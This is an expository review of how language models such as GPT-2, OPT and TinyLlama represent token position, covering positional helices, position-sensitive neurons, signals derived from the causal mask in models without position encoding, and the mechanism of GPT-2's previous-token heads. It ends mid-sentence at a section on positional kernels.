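In GPT-2, a prompt that repeats one token, such as "hello" 1,024 times, shows the position signal more directly than averaging over texts does. Subtracting the residual stream's average over all positions at a given layer removes whatever is specific to "hello" and leaves that layer's *extended positional embeddings*. Before the first layer, these are the learned position vectors minus their mean. The choice of word makes little difference, and averaging over 100 different repeated words gives almost the same result.

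By layer 2, counting from zero, the extended positional embeddings still form a helix, and it lies in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original. The angles between the two subspaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees, where 0 would mean a shared direction and 90 a perpendicular one. But the vectors for individual positions have moved within that space. If position 100 pointed north on the original helix, it might point east on the new one, and weights that detected position 100 by its northward direction would now detect some other position. Components in the middle of the network, and any probes applied there, therefore have to use the new directions.

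Heads in the earliest layers that spread their attention roughly evenly over the preceding tokens appear to write the new helix, and early previous-token heads then read it. Song and Zhong's measurements also suggest that the model rewrites the position signal and doesn't just pass it along. In GPT-2, the average stream vector is about 11 times longer after the first layer than before it, and its direction is almost unrelated to the original. The input vectors therefore soon make up only a small part of the stream, yet every later layer except the last few has a clear position curve.

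The repeated-token test can mislead in models without position vectors. For these models, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged the stream vectors at each position over 32,000 text samples. They call each average a positional vector, and it equals μ plus Song and Zhong's position part. They count the context part and the remainder as semantic.

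Researchers continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in versions with RoPE, ALiBi and no position encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors, while those of later tokens were nearly alike. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across the whole input. The researchers found the same first-layer pattern in three larger RoPE models, Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B. These models build up a position code over several layers, whereas GPT-2 starts with a complete one and changes it.

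Dong and colleagues suspected the first tokens serve as anchors for the rest. To test this, they removed the position-dependent part of the first four tokens' attention values and measured the positional vectors of tokens beyond position 256. In the model without position encoding, the new vectors no longer resembled the old ones (a cosine of −0.18), and perplexity rose from 7.56 to over 1,000. Removing the same part at positions 4 to 256 instead left a cosine of 0.90 and a perplexity of 10.2. These results are good evidence that the first tokens serve as anchors in that model.

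The evidence is weaker for RoPE. In the RoPE version of TinyLlama, removing only the positional variation again pushed perplexity above 1,000. But deleting the first four tokens' values entirely raised it only from 6.06 to 11.98 and left the later positional vectors largely intact, with a cosine of 0.84. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity also exceeded 1,000 after the partial removal but was only 16.3 after the complete one. If losing position had caused the collapse, deleting the values entirely should have done at least as much damage. A more likely explanation is that the partial removal leaves heavily attended tokens with an average value vector that the model does not normally get from them.

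Another experiment shows that the version without position encoding uses its positional vectors. Dong and colleagues had trained it on inputs of 2,048 tokens, and on longer texts its positional vectors took values that had not occurred in training. The researchers stretched the familiar vectors over a longer range by interpolation and inserted them after one early layer:

$$\hat h_t=h_t-p_t+\alpha\,\hat p_t$$

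Here *p̂_t* is the stretched vector and α adjusts its strength. The first four tokens kept their own vectors. On book texts of 4,096 tokens, perplexity fell from over 1,000 to 15.6. At the original length, it rose slightly, from 11.9 to 13.5. Since the intervention replaced only the averaged position signal, that signal must have been a large part of the failure on long texts.

### Neurons that fire by position

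MLP neurons can turn these smooth curves into on/off signals. GPT-2's first MLP layer is mostly insensitive to position, because the input directions that affect it most are nearly perpendicular to the position vectors. But a few of its 3,072 neurons can be exceptions without affecting the overall pattern.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such exceptions in OPT, a family of models with learned position vectors. They covered sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use the function max(0, *x*), so each one is either active or exactly zero. The researchers recorded how often each neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. They then calculated the mutual information between activity and position, which measures how much knowing the position tells you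 about whether the neuron is active:

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\log\frac{f_t}{f}+(1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

*f_t* is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position *t*, and *f* is the average of *f_t* over all positions. If the neuron is active equally often at every position, *f_t* equals *f*, so both logarithms and the result are zero. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69.

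Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05, a fairly low threshold. A neuron that is active 70% of the time in the first half of the context and 30% in the second scores 0.08 and passes, although content must also affect it. The threshold can also miss neurons that depend entirely on position, including neurons active only at the first few positions, which had prompted the search. For example, a neuron that is always on for the first ten tokens and never afterwards scores only 0.03, because it is off almost everywhere.

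The researchers grouped the positional neurons by the shape of their activity curve:

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly as position increases. In the strong form, they are on at every position within certain ranges and off everywhere else, whatever the text.
- Neurons with both extremes do not oscillate, but are always on in some range and always off in another. Most of them switch once, at a certain position.
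- Neurons with one extreme are always on, or always off, in some range, and depend on the text elsewhere.
- The remaining neurons change their frequency with position but are never fully on or fully off over any range.

A helix like GPT-2's could produce both kinds of sharp switch. A neuron whose input weights lie in the plane of the circle computes

$$\max\bigl(0,\ a\cos(\omega t-\varphi)+b\bigr)$$

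where *a* and φ are the size and direction of its weights and *b* is its bias. If *b* is zero, the neuron is on for half of each turn and off for the other half, and changing φ shifts all its ranges by the same amount. A neuron that reads the helix's axis instead gets an input that rises steadily, so it switches once. This is only a sketch of how the neurons could work, and Voita and colleagues did not derive OPT's activity curves from its position vectors.

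In the second layer of the 125M model, ten strongly oscillatory neurons have similar patterns of ranges, each shifted by a different amount. Together they cover all the positions, and none is redundant. Overlapping ranges like these can locate a token more precisely than any single neuron. If neuron A is on at positions 1 to 4, B at 3 to 6 and C at 5 to 8, then the token is at position 1 or 2 when only A is on, 3 or 4 when A and B are on, 5 or 6 when B and C are on, and 7 or 8 when only C is on. Where a pattern repeats further along, neurons that switch on or off only once can show which repetition the token is in.

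This precise code appears mainly in the smaller models. Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger OPT models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons with both extremes also disappear, and those with one extreme become more common. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on absolute position and more on something more meaningful. Their data are also consistent with large models spreading the same information over many weakly responding neurons or leaving it in directions of the residual stream, since a count of single neurons above a threshold would miss both.

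Whether oscillatory neurons appear also depends on training time. When the researchers trained new 125M models on a smaller dataset, oscillatory neurons appeared after 300,000 batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. Strong positional neurons of other types were already present at 50,000. A version without position encoding also developed strong positional neurons, so a neuron can fire based on position without position vectors. That version had no oscillatory neurons within 300,000 batches.

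### What the firing pattern leaves open

Neurons of this kind recur across training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random initialisations, looking for neurons with counterparts in the other models that were active on the same tokens across 100 million tokens of text. Only 1–5% of neurons met their standard. Using the same measure as Voita and colleagues, they found position neurons with a variety of curves, concentrated in layers 0 to 2.

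Gurnee and colleagues found the existence of these neurons somewhat surprising, because GPT-2 could have stored their outputs directly in its position vectors. The learned table of position vectors has a separate entry for every position, so it could hold sharp switches as well as smooth curves. A neuron's ability to turn a smooth curve into a sharp switch therefore doesn't fully explain why the model has these neurons. Their existence alone doesn't show what the model gains from them.

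Many neurons add a vector to the stream that clearly raises or lowers the logits of particular words. Voita and colleagues report that the vectors of strong positional neurons do not seem to promote any meaningful set of words. This suggests that later heads and MLPs use these vectors, but the neurons' activity curves do not show which ones do, or whether any do. The way the ten neurons in the 125M model divide up the positions does not show this either. All ten are needed to cover the positions, but the model might predict equally well without one of them, because the same information is available from the position vectors.

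Ablation gives a partial answer. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Gurnee and colleagues, reports that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions, most of all for neurons in early layers. Position neurons are concentrated in those layers, but so are neurons that respond to one particular word, and the experiment removed them together. A more specific test would give a neuron at position 50 the activation it normally has at position 500, leave the text unchanged, and measure the change in later attention patterns and in the prediction.

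It is also unclear how far these findings apply to newer models, because neither study establishes that models with RoPE have position neurons. OPT and GPT-2 both have learned position vectors. Gurnee and colleagues also searched Pythia-160M, which uses RoPE, and found about the same share of universal neurons as in GPT-2 medium, but the position neurons they describe are from GPT-2.

Such neurons are possible in principle, since the averages for Llama 2 and the RoPE version of TinyLlama show some absolute position in the residual stream, but the signal is much weaker than in GPT-2 and may be hard for a single neuron to separate from content. Among the small models that Lequeu and colleagues trained, the RoPE version only weakly encoded a token's place in the document's larger structure. However, those models lack a causal mask, which is a source of absolute position in Llama and other text-generating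 models.

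## How the causal mask alone can supply position

A NoPE model, which has no explicit position encoding, can still compute each token's approximate position. The causal mask lets the first token attend to one token, the second to two, and so on, so anything that depends on the number of visible tokens also depends on position. An attention head can output a fraction that shrinks as this number grows. It cannot output the number directly because its attention weights always sum to 1.

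### Counting with an average

Suppose a head gives every visible token the same weight, and its value is 1 for the BOS token at the start of the text and 0 for every other token. At position *t*, counting BOS as position 1, each weight is 1/*t*, so the output is

$$\text{output}_t=\frac{1}{t}\cdot 1+\frac{t-1}{t}\cdot 0=\frac{1}{t}$$

For BOS followed by "the cat sat", the head outputs 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which is 1/*t* at position *t*. Any other three words would give the same numbers. The next MLP can convert 1/*t* into *t*.

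*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* uses the mask and the softmax in this way to prove that a first layer can recover absolute position. The proof reserves three entries of each token's embedding. The first is 1 for every token, and the head builds its keys from this entry alone, so all the keys are the same and the weights are uniform. The second is 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token. The third starts at 0 so that a result can be written there. The other entries can hold any values, and the other heads can compute anything that doesn't change these three entries.

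Neighbouring positions become harder to distinguish as *t* grows, because their outputs differ by only 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)). This is about 0.009 at *t* = 10 and 0.000001 at *t* = 1,000. To output *t* itself, the MLP has to magnify these differences about 110 times at position 10 and about a million times at position 1,000. Rounding adds to the difficulty. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values available near 0.001 are about 0.0000076 apart, so seven or eight neighbouring positions would share one value. The doubt that Barbero and colleagues raised about the proof matters here, because the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem. That theorem guarantees that some sufficiently wide MLP can approximate the conversion, but not that an MLP of ordinary size learns to do it.

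Once the residual stream contains positions, later heads can compute distances. If a query at position *i* contains (−*i*, 1) and a key at position *j* contains (1, *j*), their dot product is *j* − *i*, which favours recent tokens much as ALiBi does. The same paper proves more generally that, from the second layer on, an attention score can be the sum of a content term and a function of distance.

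### What trained models do

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but experiments are needed to tell whether training finds them. Haviv and colleagues trained text-generating models with and without position encodings. The models trained on Wikipedia text (WikiText-103) had 247 million parameters, and those trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text, had 1.3 billion. The table gives their perplexities, where lower is better.

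| Position encoding | WikiText-103 | The Pile |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20.97 | 13.10 |
| Learned vectors | 20.42 | 13.05 |
| Sines and cosines | 20.16 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 12.51 |

The NoPE models came last, but only narrowly behind those with learned vectors. On the Pile, the gap to ALiBi shrank with model size, from 2.21 at 125 million parameters to 0.59 at 1.3 billion. The gap grew with input length, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048. Barbero and colleagues later trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. It was 4.86 without position encoding and 4.46 with RoPE, so explicit encoding still helps at that size.

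Haviv and colleagues also trained a probe on each layer of their 1.3-billion-parameter models to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. In the NoPE model, probe accuracy started at chance. Within four layers it was higher than in the ALiBi model, and by the middle layers it was about the same as in the model with learned position vectors. The predictions were more accurate near the start of the text than further along, as expected from a signal like 1/*t*.

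To test whether the model's predictions depend on word order, the researchers chose a random token and shuffled all the tokens before it. The average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, equivalent to guessing among roughly 60,000 equally likely tokens instead of 55. The predictions clearly depend on word order, but this does not show that the model uses the absolute positions that the probe recovered. Shuffling also breaks up phrases, and it would disrupt any mechanism that is sensitive to order.

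Attention patterns suggest that NoPE models may rely more on distance. *The Impact of Positional Encoding* compared models of about 107 million parameters trained on tasks such as copying and addition. For each layer, it found the most similar pair of heads between a NoPE model and a model with another encoding. The NoPE patterns were closest to those from T5's learned distance biases and furthest from those from absolute vectors and RoPE. Because the measure uses only the best-matching pair, it shows that some heads behave alike but doesn't establish that the two models handle position the same way overall.

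These NoPE models also handled inputs longer than those in training at least as well as models with explicit encodings did. But *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) calls this ability extremely weak, because it extends only from training lengths of about 20 to test lengths of about 40.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) argues that the mask does not really simulate a position encoding. The researchers trained models on data in which certain positions mattered more than others. Models with sine and cosine vectors or RoPE learned to favour either end of the sequence, but models with the causal mask alone learned to favour only the beginning. The paper argues that if the mask could replace an encoding, a model should be able to learn to favour any position. This is good evidence that the mask cannot fully replace an encoding.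 It is weaker evidence against the 1/*t* account, which predicts that the model can separate early positions much better than late ones.

### Signals that need no special token

The 1/*t* construction depends on a token that marks the start. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) found a signal that needs neither a start token nor training. They fed 512 random vectors into a NoPE network with frozen random weights and trained a probe to predict each vector's position from the network's outputs. The probe's average error was below the 128 positions that would result from always guessing the middle, and it fell further with more layers.

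The signal comes from averaging. With small random weights, all the attention scores are close to zero, so a head attends almost evenly to the visible tokens. The average of *m* independent random numbers has 1/*m* of the variance of a single one, so the vector that attention adds to the stream gets shorter as *m* grows. At position *m*, the variance of each of its entries is

$$\operatorname{Var}(o_m)\approx\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m}$$

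where *d* is the width of the stream and σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With Chi and colleagues' values, *d* = 768 and σ = 0.02, this is 0.094 at position 1, 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00019 at position 500.

This signal survives the normalisation before the next component, which scales all vectors to about the same length, because the stream also contains the token's own embedding. The embedding's entries have a variance of σ², or 0.0004. The variance from attention is about 236 times as large as this at position 1 and about half as large at position 500. Rescaling the whole vector leaves this ratio unchanged, so a later component can still use it.

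In the lowest layer of a trained NoPE model, Chi and colleagues found nearly the even attention and shrinking variance that the theory predicts, but higher layers departed from it. The theory also explains why BERT-type models fail without position vectors. With no mask, every token averages over the whole input, so the variance is the same at every position.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, point to another result of the same averaging, which is that nearby tokens end up with similar vectors. The average at position 10 shares nine of its ten terms with the average at position 9, but only one with position 1. If attention is uniform and the tokens' value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the averages at positions *s* and *t*, with *s* < *t*, is

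$$\cos(\bar v_s,\bar v_t)=\sqrt{s/t}$$

The cosine similarity is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10, 0.71 for positions 5 and 10, and 0.32 for positions 1 and 10. A later head compares tokens through the dot products of queries and keys, so it could use this similarity to favour nearby tokens without computing an absolute position. Adjacent positions also become harder to tell apart later in the sequence, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 for positions 999 and 1,000.

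### Which account fits

These accounts are compatible, because a single head with uniform attention produces all of these signals in a text that starts with BOS. The question is which of them trained models use.

Zuo and colleagues compared similarity with variance in six-layer NoPE models trained on digit tasks. They took pairs of earlier tokens and scored how often the token nearer to the current one also had the more similar vector, which would be about 0.5 by chance. They also scored how consistently the variances followed token order. The table shows two of their four tasks, reversing a string of digits and finding the first occurrence of a digit.

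| Task and signal | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reversal, similarity | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Reversal, variance | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| First occurrence, similarity | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| First occurrence, variance | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On the reversal task, the variance is well ordered after the first layer but close to chance in layer 5. This fits Chi and colleagues' finding that the effect survives training mainly in the lowest layer. On the other task, however, variance scores higher than similarity in every layer except the second. Similarity scores higher on average across the four tasks, but these results are not conclusive.

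Zuo and colleagues' probes support similarity more clearly. They trained each probe on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on the digits 0 to 4, so it could not succeed by memorising tokens. Probes that received only a vector's cosine similarity with the last token's vector were the most accurate in almost every layer. In layers 2 to 6 of the trained models, probes that received only the variance did worse than those that received the full vector. But all the sequences had 32 tokens, so a token's distance from the end also gave its position. The probes therefore show that similarity encodes distance from the last token, but not whether the model converts that distance into absolute position.

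Some other results bear on the choice:

- Chi and colleagues' random inputs contained no BOS token, so the 1/*t* construction cannot explain why their probe worked.
- When Zuo and colleagues made the initial weights ten times larger than usual (σ = 0.2), the similarity scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.73. At the same σ, Chi and colleagues still found that variance fell with position in the first layer. The networks differed in other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.
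- In the NoPE version of TinyLlama, Dong and colleagues found that the positional vectors beyond position 256 depended heavily on the first four tokens. With uniform attention, four tokens contribute less than 2% of an average over 256, so neither the variance nor the similarity account would predict such a strong dependence. An account in which the first tokens act as a marker, as BOS does in the 1/*t* construction, fits better.

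Zuo and colleagues doubt that variance and similarity fully explain how their models represent position. The models could solve tasks that require exact positions, but a probe could not recover position perfectly from either signal.

### When every token is identical

All these signals depend on differences between tokens. If every token is the same, including the first, a head's weighted average equals the value at each token. With a value of 4 at every token, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.8 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 4, and so does any other set of weights that sums to 1. The same holds in every later layer, so in a string of only "a" tokens, the network gives the same output at the first "a" as at the thousandth.

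RoPE and the biases in T5 and ALiBi do not help here, because they change only the attention weights and not the values. GPT-2 avoids this limitation because its position vectors make the tokens different from the start. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves more generally that letting the attention weights depend in any way on position, input length and earlier states is not enough for a causal transformer to approximate every function in the class that the paper considers. Putting a normalised position into the residual stream is enough.

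A BOS token breaks the symmetry between identical tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains nothing from other tokens. In "BOS a a a", a head with uniform attention gives BOS a weight of 1/2 at the first "a", 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. The three copies therefore enter the second layer with different vectors, although the differences between successive copies shrink as the string gets longer.

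### What a single NoPE head cannot do

Repeated tokens cause another problem, even with BOS. Barbero and colleagues state in Proposition 5.2 that a NoPE attention head cannot learn to attend almost entirely to the previous token, or almost entirely to the current one. Their definition of such a pattern requires that, for any small ε, the head can give the chosen token a weight above 1 − ε at every position up to some maximum length.

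Their counterexample is BOS followed by two copies of the same token. At the second copy, the query has the same dot product with both copies' keys, because the keys are identical. If *a*₁ is the score for BOS and *a* the score for each copy, each copy gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a_1}+2e^{a}}=\frac{1}{e^{a_1-a}+2}<\frac{1}{2}$$

The head therefore can't put most of its weight on one of the two keys, whereas a RoPE head can, because rotation gives them different scores.

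Even in varied text, a first-layer head in a NoPE model has no general way to find the previous token. In "the dog chased the cat", the score between "cat" and "the" is the same for both occurrences of "the", although only the second comes just before "cat". In some sentences the previous token may happen to score highest. Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE, does have a previous-token head in its first layer. Barbero and colleagues point out that a NoPE model could not reliably learn one there.

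The proof concerns a head in isolation, and Barbero and colleagues make no claim about several heads in sequence. From the second layer on, two copies of a word usually have different vectors, so their keys can differ. If earlier layers had computed exact positions, a later head could even attend to the previous token precisely. Suppose its query at position *i* contains (2(*i* − 1), 1) and its key at position *j* contains (*j*, −*j*²). The score is then

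$$2j(i-1)-j^2=(i-1)^2-\bigl(j-(i-1)\bigr)^2$$

which is highest when *j* is *i* − 1, and one point lower for the tokens on either side. Multiplying the scores by 5 would give the previous token about 99% of the weight. But the head needs positions that are accurate to less than a token, and with a signal like 1/*t* this gets harder as the text gets longer. A NoPE model may instead learn an approximate previous-token head, which favours the last few tokens and works well on most text.

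### Position from the mask in GPT-2's acronym circuit

GPT-2 has position vectors, but it seems to use the causal mask as well, both to tell adjacent tokens apart and to complete acronyms. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied how GPT-2 small continues "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ", one letter at a time. Their 800 prompts used rare acronyms, so that the model could not rely on memory, and nouns that GPT-2 splits into the capital letter and the rest of the word. On average, the correct letter's logit was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong letter.

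To find the circuit, the researchers inserted activations from three kinds of altered prompt into normal runs. When testing how the model predicts the third letter of the acronym in "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", they replaced the current word ("Lender" with "Tandem"), the earlier words ("Cane Knee" with "Ego Icy") or the letters already written ("CK" with "BJ").

Replacing the word whose letter comes next revealed four *letter mover heads*, 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). From the token just before each prediction, these heads attend mainly to that word's capital letter and copy it to the output. Replacing the earlier words revealed a weaker route. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 pass information from one capital letter to the next, and head 5.8 and two of the letter movers carry it to the position where the model makes its prediction. Heads 2.2 and 4.11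 are also previous-token heads that Wang and colleagues found in the same model. The letters already written had a larger effect than this route, so the model mostly uses those letters to track its position in the acronym.

García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the output of every head with its average over the prompts, which pushed the logit difference below zero. They then restored the eight heads one by one, and the logit difference rose to the full model's level. The eight heads are therefore enough to copy the letters. But because all the prompts had the same layout, the averages can preserve a fixed position signal, so other heads may help supply the position.

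Position matters most for the first letter, because the model has no earlier letters to go by. One experiment tested whether this information comes from GPT-2's position vectors by swapping those of the first and third capital letters. The attention of head 8.11 hardly changed, and results were similar for the other letter movers and the other pairs of words.

They then tested an idea from Heimersheim and Janiak's 2023 study of a four-layer model, that a model can infer a token's position from how much the token attends to BOS. Later tokens have more tokens to attend to, so BOS tends to get less of their attention. With uniform attention, its share would again be 1/*t*, which is 1/3 at the first capital letter (the third token) and 1/7 at the third capital letter (the seventh token).

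For each head, the researchers swapped the attention weights from the first and third capital letters to BOS. They selected the heads where this lowered the logit difference by at least 1% and applied all those swaps together. When they also swapped the position vectors of the two letters, the average prediction for the first letter of the acronym changed from the first word's initial to the third word's. Most of the change in head 8.11's attention came from the BOS swaps. A combined drop in performance was likely because the researchers had selected heads where swapping made the predictions worse. The switch to the third word is a more specific result, which one would expect if head 8.11 uses position to find the first word.

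The second and third letters changed less, since the model can also use the letters already written. Only the swap between the first and third words had much effect, probably because the other pairs are closer together. The results were the same with made-up words of varying length, so the circuit does not seem to need a fixed number of tokens between the capital letters.

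## How GPT-2 finds the previous token

Two heads in the acronym circuit, 2.2 and 4.11, are previous-token heads. Most tasks need such a head because they depend on the order of words or word fragments. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Head 4.11 is also written L4H11.

### The lookup hypothesis

A previous-token head in GPT-2 could work by matching its query at position *t* to the key that contains the learned vector for position *t* − 1. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this mechanism in the first layer of a small model with two attention layers.

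A head that looks up the previous token by its position needs a distinct vector for each position. Averaging GPT-2 small's position vectors in groups of ten makes positions 50 to 59, for example, share one vector. At position 57, a lookup head could still find the right group, but position alone would give equal scores to the group's eight visible tokens, 50 to 57. Yet the averaging hardly changes the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, the model's main previous-token heads.

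The model's predictions also change little when position vectors are averaged. One prompt had GPT-2 small repeat a series of strings, the last of which was "apple orange". With averaging, the model still gave "apple" or a variant of it more than 99% probability as the first word. When the string was "orange apple", it gave "orange" an equally high probability. Averaging over groups of 5 or 20 positions makes little difference either, and performance starts to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

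These heads therefore don't need precise position vectors to find the previous token, though they may still use the vectors for approximate position, which averaging preserves. Averaging also matters for L0H4 and L0H7, two first-layer heads with no earlier heads to supply a substitute.

### Blocking attention in the early layers

The causal mask is the other available source of information about token order. It lets position 57 attend to one more token than position 56, so an early head that averages over all visible tokens produces different outputs at the two positions, even if their position vectors are identical.

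A second experiment tested whether L4H11 depends on this kind of information. It left the position vectors intact but, in layers 0 to 3, zeroed the attention from every fifth token to the token before it. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern, so L4H11 must use information that earlier heads gather from the preceding token, which intact position vectors cannot fully replace.

The edit is too broad to show what that something is. It blocks both the heads in layers 0 to 3 that spread their attention evenly and the early previous-token heads in those layers, such as L2H2. It also removes both the preceding token's identity and any position signal. Blocking only the heads that spread their attention evenly, while holding L2H2's attention fixed, would be a more specific test.

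### How the early heads work

L2H2's attention scores, before the mask and the softmax, suggest how it finds the previous token. Near the current token, the scores rise with position, so tokens after the current one score higher. The mask removes those later tokens. The rise alone would then give the current token the highest score, but its score is much lower than its neighbours' scores, so the previous token has the highest score instead.

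Suppose the scores rise by 1 per position and the current token has a penalty of 3. Adding a constant to every score does not affect the softmax, so we can set the current token's positional score to zero.

| Token | Score from position | Penalty | Total score | Attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0.08 |
| One back | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.58 |
| Two back | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0.21 |
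| Three back | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0.08 |
| All earlier tokens | −4 and lower | 0 | −4 and lower | 0.05 |

Without the penalty, the current token would get 0.63 of the attention and the previous token only 0.23. But a larger penalty can't make the pattern much sharper, because the token two back always has 37% of the previous token's weight. Even if the current token got no attention, the previous token would get only 0.63. With a slope of *s* per token, the previous token can get at most 1 − *e*^(−*s*), so reaching 99% would take a slope of about 4.6.

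The rising scores seem to come from the helix that position signals form in GPT-2's residual stream. A query that points directly at one position on the helix gives almost the same score to that position and its neighbours. L2H2's query instead seems to point along the curve, in the direction of later positions. On the circular part of the helix, for a token *k* places after the chosen position, the two kinds of query give

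$$\text{pointing at the position: }\cos(\omega k)\qquad\text{pointing along the curve: }\sin(\omega k)$$

*Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1* reports that the periodic part of GPT-2's position vectors repeats every 512 tokens, half the maximum input length. If the layer-2 helix turns at the same rate, it turns 0.7 degrees per token. Moving by one token then changes the cosine by about 0.00008 and the sine by 0.012, about 160 times as much.

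The larger difference matters because the position directions also contain some information about words, which acts as noise. In *Simply reverse engineering*, setting the token embeddings to zero in the roughly 30 residual stream entries that matter most for position slightly lowered GPT-2's loss. This suggests word information in those entries does some harm. GPT-2 could not have learned this edit in training, because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and produce logits.

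A sine alone would not be enough over long distances, because it would give tokens between 256 and 512 places back higher scores than the current position. The helix's steady rise along its axis could prevent this.

The penalty depends on the token's identity, because L2H2 gives lower scores to tokens whose embeddings match the current token's. The current token always matches itself, but when a word occurs twice in a row, as in "very very", the previous token also matches and is penalized. With the numbers above, attention to the previous token then falls from 0.58 to 0.06, while the token two back gets 0.48. Repeated tokens do disrupt previous-token attention in GPT-2 small, including in L4H11. A lookup based only on position would not make these errors, so they are good evidence for the penalty.

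### How L4H11 differs

Attention heads vary in how much they attend to the previous token. One analysis of GPT-2 small averaged each head's attention at every offset over a set of prompts. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token received more attention on average than the token at any other offset. This criterion is loose, since a head could meet it while giving most of its attention to other tokens.

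A stricter measure is a head's average attention at the offset it attends to second most, divided by its average at the offset it attends to most. This ratio is 0.01 for L4H11, 0.18 for L5H6 and 0.33 for both L2H2 and L3H3. The next seven heads range from 0.43 to 0.52. In the worked example, the token two back gets 0.37 times the attention of the previous token, so L2H2 and L3H3 would need a slope of about 1. L4H11's attention is far sharper than this mechanism would produce with that slope.

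L4H11 also differs from earlier heads in its scores, which are high at the previous token rather than low at the current one. The low score at the current token is clearest in six heads in layers 1 to 3: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. A head can easily favour or penalise tokens that match the current token, but to favour the previous token it needs information that identifies that token. The proposed explanation is that L4H11 combines the outputs of earlier, less precise previous-token heads.

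Blurred signals from the early heads could still produce a sharp pattern in L4H11. Suppose the early heads write a blend of earlier tokens into the stream, with weights of 0.58 for the previous token and 0.21 for the one before it. If L4H11 scores each token at 12.5 times its share of the blend, the two scores differ by 4.6. After the softmax, the previous token gets about 100 times as much attention as the one before it, which matches L4H11's ratio of 0.01. This calculation assumes that L4H11 can tell the parts of the blend apart, and the code that the early heads use is unknown.

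Averaging the position signal in the residual stream in groups of ten, as in the first experiment but at a later layer, also supports the division into two stages. Averaging just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's attention pattern, while averaging just before L4H11 had little effect on L4H11. The early heads therefore need a precise position signal, but the position vectors at the input don't have to be precise, because layers 0 and 1 can rebuild enough precision from the mask.

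These interventions give causal evidence that L2H2 needs a precise position signal at its own layer, that L4H11 does not, and that L4H11 depends on attention to the preceding token in earlier layers. Attention patterns only suggest that heads that spread their attention evenly write the signal for L2H2, and that L4H11 reads the six early heads in particular. Path patching from each of those six heads into L4H11's query and key would directly test whether L4H11 reads them.

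Most of this work appeared on research forums in 2023 and covers only GPT-2 small. Its main evidence is attention plots from a few prompts, compared by eye. Wang and colleagues' tests independently support L4H11's label, as does *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which gave the head the same label based on all the features it examined. Neither study tested how L4H11 finds the previous token.

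### Positional kernels

The positional kernel of a head is the attention pattern that its position terms would produce on their own. If the key at position *i* has a position part *P_i* and a content part *E_i*, the exponential of the score from position *n* is the product of a position factor and a content factor:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_n\cdot(P_i+E_i)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)=\underbrace{\exp\!\left(\frac{q_n\cdot P_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)}_{a_i}\ \underbrace{\exp\!\left(\frac{q_n\cdot E_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)}_{c_i}$$

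The kernel *K* normalises the position factors *a_i* so that they sum to 1, and the content factors *c_i* then reweight it to give the head's actual attention:

$$K_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_{j\le n}a_j},\qquad A_{ni}=\frac{K_i\,c_i}{\sum_{j\le n}K_j\,c_j}$$

In the worked example, the kernel gives 0.63 to the current token, 0.23 to the previous one and 0.09 to the one before that. The penalty of 3 gives the current token a content factor of *e*^(−3), or 0.05, and the other tokens have a content factor of 1. Multiplying the kernel weights by these factors and normalising again gives the previous token 0.58. A head can therefore attend mostly to the previous token even if its kernel peaks at the current one.

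Kernels in GPT-2 small fall into three broad shapes:

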